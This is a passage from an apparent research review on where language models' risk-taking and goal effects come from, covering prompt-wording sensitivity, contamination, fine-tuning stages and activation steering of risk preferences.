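Jev's answers to another problem varied greatly with the wording. People often judge that someone is more likely to have a certain job and belong to an activist group than to have the job at all, though the combination can't be more likely than the job alone. Jev avoided this mistake in all 500 runs of the original problem and made it in all 500 runs of an edited version. Across 30 more versions, it was wrong in 54% of runs, always right on eleven versions and always wrong on nine. Because wording can change the answers this much, one edited framing problem cannot establish that Jev had memorised the original. A set of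 30 would be much better evidence.

The two problems also show why contamination does not always make a model look more human. Published discussions of the job problem explain the correct answer, so a model that learned from them could do better than people. Framing problems have no correct choice, and discussions of them mostly report what people chose. Larrick, Heath and Wu's original goal experiments are far less famous, but they are more like framing problems in this way.

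### Before and after tuning

If models learn a tendency towards risk in training, comparing versions of the same model from different training stages should help to show where it arises. In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, Wang, Li and Chen (2025) asked pretrained and instruction-tuned models to choose between lotteries. They then fitted many kinds of utility function to each model's choices and checked how well the best one predicted choices left out of the fitting.

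The models also answered a 13-question survey on financial risk, where higher scores mean more willingness to take risks. Some prompts were neutral, some encouraged risk and some urged caution.

| Model | Choices predicted | Survey, neutral | Survey, risk encouraged | Survey, caution urged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, pretrained | 69.6% | 27.8 | 31.2 | 21.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, tuned | 93.9% | 25.6 | 42.2 | 14.7 |
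| Qwen2.5-7B, pretrained | 74.9% | 26.9 | 38.2 | 17.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, tuned | 82.7% | 22.7 | 44.6 | 15.9 |

Tuning made the lottery choices more predictable, especially for Llama. Wang and colleagues think the pretrained models may follow a more complicated rule, but the models may simply answer more randomly. Either way, a pretrained model could still have learned something about goals even if its answers are too unstable to show a clear effect.

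The survey scores were close under the neutral prompt, but tuning increased the effect of instructions, widening the gap between the risk-taking and cautious prompts from 10 points to 27 for Llama and from 20 to 29 for Qwen. Since a target is partly an instruction, tuning could make a model respond more strongly to a target without changing its attitude to losses.

Examples in the prompt worked much less well than instructions. Wang and colleagues showed models up to 40 choices made by an imaginary person with a particular utility function, but this did not help the models choose as that person would. Yechiam and Tarabeih easily changed GPT-4o's choices with texts that either reported what people had done with the same bets or described the bias in words. Wang and colleagues' models instead had to infer an attitude from examples and apply it to new lotteries. Models may copy a stated tendency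 much more easily than they infer one, which could explain the different results.

Further training worked where the examples had not, as in Buchanan and Foster's work on risk attitudes. Wang and colleagues' targets included the 1992 value function with a reference point of 500. After the more effective of two training methods, the models' choices matched the function's on 85% to 93% of new lotteries. The function itself could reach only 95%, because the choices included some randomness. Training can evidently produce choices that fit a human-like curve. But the reference point stayed the same throughout, so it is unclear whether these models would move it to 300 if a prompt set a goal of 300.

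*AI as Decision-Maker* (2024) found that fine-tuning changed a model's attitude to risk itself. A pretrained Mistral model mostly gave risk-seeking answers. Tuning it to be harmless, helpful and honest made it much more risk averse, while tuning it only to be harmless made its answers strongly risk neutral. Developers' efforts to make models safe may therefore remove some of the risk taking that models learn from text.

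*Mind the (DH) Gap!* compared checkpoints of Olmo-3 after each of three common training stages: supervised fine-tuning on example answers, training on preferred answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards good results. It found no systematic change in risky choices from the last two stages. The model's conversational and reasoning versions already differed after supervised fine-tuning, and the study attributes these differences mainly to mathematical training.

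At least for the certainty effect, pretraining still seems to influence which way tuning pushes a model, even when the pretrained model shows little of the bias. Itzhak and colleagues found opposite scores on this effect in OLMo and T5. The difference emerged mostly during instruction tuning, since the pretrained models had scored 0.00 and 0.09. But when the researchers swapped the instruction data, most versions of each model kept their original direction.

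### Changing risk taking from the inside

Researchers can also change a model's choices by steering, which means adding a pattern to the model's hidden states without altering the prompt or retraining the model. Lee and colleagues did this with LLaMA and Gemma.

Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, derived such a pattern from the choices of Gemma-2-9B. The model repeatedly chose between two gambles that could pay $0, $50 or $100. Each time, the researchers kept the gamble it chose and replaced the other with a random one. With π(z) as the strength of the model's preference for the current gamble z, they assumed that a new gamble z′ wins with probability:

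A = π(z′) / (π(z) + π(z′))

If the model likes one gamble three times as much as another, it therefore chooses that gamble 75% of the time. Over thousands of choices, the gambles that survive most often are the ones the model prefers. Zhu and colleagues then looked for a pattern in the model's hidden states that predicted this preference.

Adding the pattern made Gemma more likely to take risky options, and subtracting it made Gemma more cautious, for both gains and losses. A pattern built from the difference between words like "danger" and words like "safety" had little effect on choices. The pattern from Gemma's own choices also changed its ratings of everyday risks. When pushed towards risk, for instance, Gemma described stealing a cable connection as a relatively minor offence.

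Gemma's preferences did not resemble those that expected utility theory or prospect theory predicts. The experiment is therefore evidence that the model stores something that affects its risk taking, but not that it stores the human value function. The experiment also can't show which texts or which stage of training produced what the model stores.

Newer work suggests that models have no single setting for risk. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared nine ways of building steering patterns in four open models. The models completed personality and risk questionnaires and played two games. In one, they turned over cards for points but risked hitting a losing card. In the other, they pumped up a balloon that earned more as it grew but could burst.

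Patterns built from descriptions of risk-loving people changed the questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 tests, but did not reliably change play in any of 40 tests. Patterns built from the models' own play changed play in all 16 tests, but had only weak, inconsistent effects on the questionnaires. A pattern built from play in either the card game or the balloon game kept only about 7% of its effect in the other game.

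Patterns built from instructions to take risks in a particular game seemed to affect both play and questionnaire answers. But when Kocielnik and colleagues removed the part of each pattern related to superficial cues, such as picking larger numbers, only 32% of the effect on play remained.

This fits poorly with a simple version of the view that models inherit the pattern from human text. A model may learn from text what a risk-taking person is like, and be able to describe itself as one, without using that knowledge when it makes choices. A tendency to gamble when below a target might also be specific to one kind of task, so finding it in a sales story would be weak evidence that it exists in a card game.

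A similar gap between representing something and acting on it appears in work on reference points. People tend to take more risk to win back a loss that has not yet been settled. Once it is settled, they tend to take less, as if their reference point had moved to their new balance. Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, looked for this pattern in several models. The models reacted to whether a loss was settled, but they raised their bets after larger settled losses, the opposite of what people tend to do.

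Walsh and Barkett found a pattern inside Gemma 3 4B that distinguished settled outcomes from open ones, even in new prompts. Steering the model with this pattern did not reliably change its bets. On a scale from 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs, the average bet rose by about 12 francs when they steered towards "open" and by 7 to 15 francs when they steered towards "settled", and the median change was zero in every case. The same kind of steering barely changed how the model classified the outcomes, so the intervention may have been too weak. Still, a model could represent that it is below a goal without this affecting its choice.

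Prompting is a less precise control than steering. The 2025 paper *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* compared the two by asking models to choose between a technology startup and a municipal bond fund. Prompts requesting different degrees of risk aversion made the choice probabilities jump abruptly, even in GPT-5.5. A goal sentence might likewise switch a model from one way of choosing to another instead of gradually increasing its risk-taking as the shortfall grows.

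Researchers could use steering on the beekeeper problem to help explain goal effects. They could measure how the order changes the model's hidden states, subtract that change, and see whether the model goes back to harvesting. If it did, they would have found the internal state through which the order works. They would still need to compare differently trained models to learn why the order produces that state.

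### What a prompt can call up

A prompt can only draw on what the model learned in training. Bose's prompt named the framing experiment but did not say what people choose in it, so the model had to get that from its training. Without the name, the model kept choosing the sure option. The effect required both the learned knowledge and the name, so the 62 points can't sensibly be divided between them.

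An abstract about loss aversion puts more of the answer into the prompt because it describes the bias directly. But how closely a model follows the abstract still depends on its training, which may be why GPT-4o reached 1.79 and Qwen only 1.17 with the same abstract. A prompt can also suppress a learned pattern, as Payne's mathematical version may have done by specifying a straight-line value function.

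The prompt "Your goal is to sell 80 jars" doesn't describe what people do or give advice about risk, so if a model gambles after reading it, the link between the goal and the gamble must come from training. The source could be stories about people who took chances to meet a target, or instruction tuning that trained the model to do whatever best achieves the user's aim.

To separate these two kinds of learning, researchers could fine-tune two copies of one model, one on stories in which people who are short of a target gamble and the other on stories in which they play safe. They would then give both copies the beekeeper problem with and without the order. If the copies had learned how to treat a shortfall from the stories, their choices should differ mainly when the order is present. If they were just trying to fill the order, both should wait.

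A model that gambles only when the prompt contains a goal may still have learned to do so from people. In experiments by Larrick, Heath and Wu, people also took more risk after someone gave them a specific goal, but this doesn't show that the goal explained their choices independently of anything about the people.
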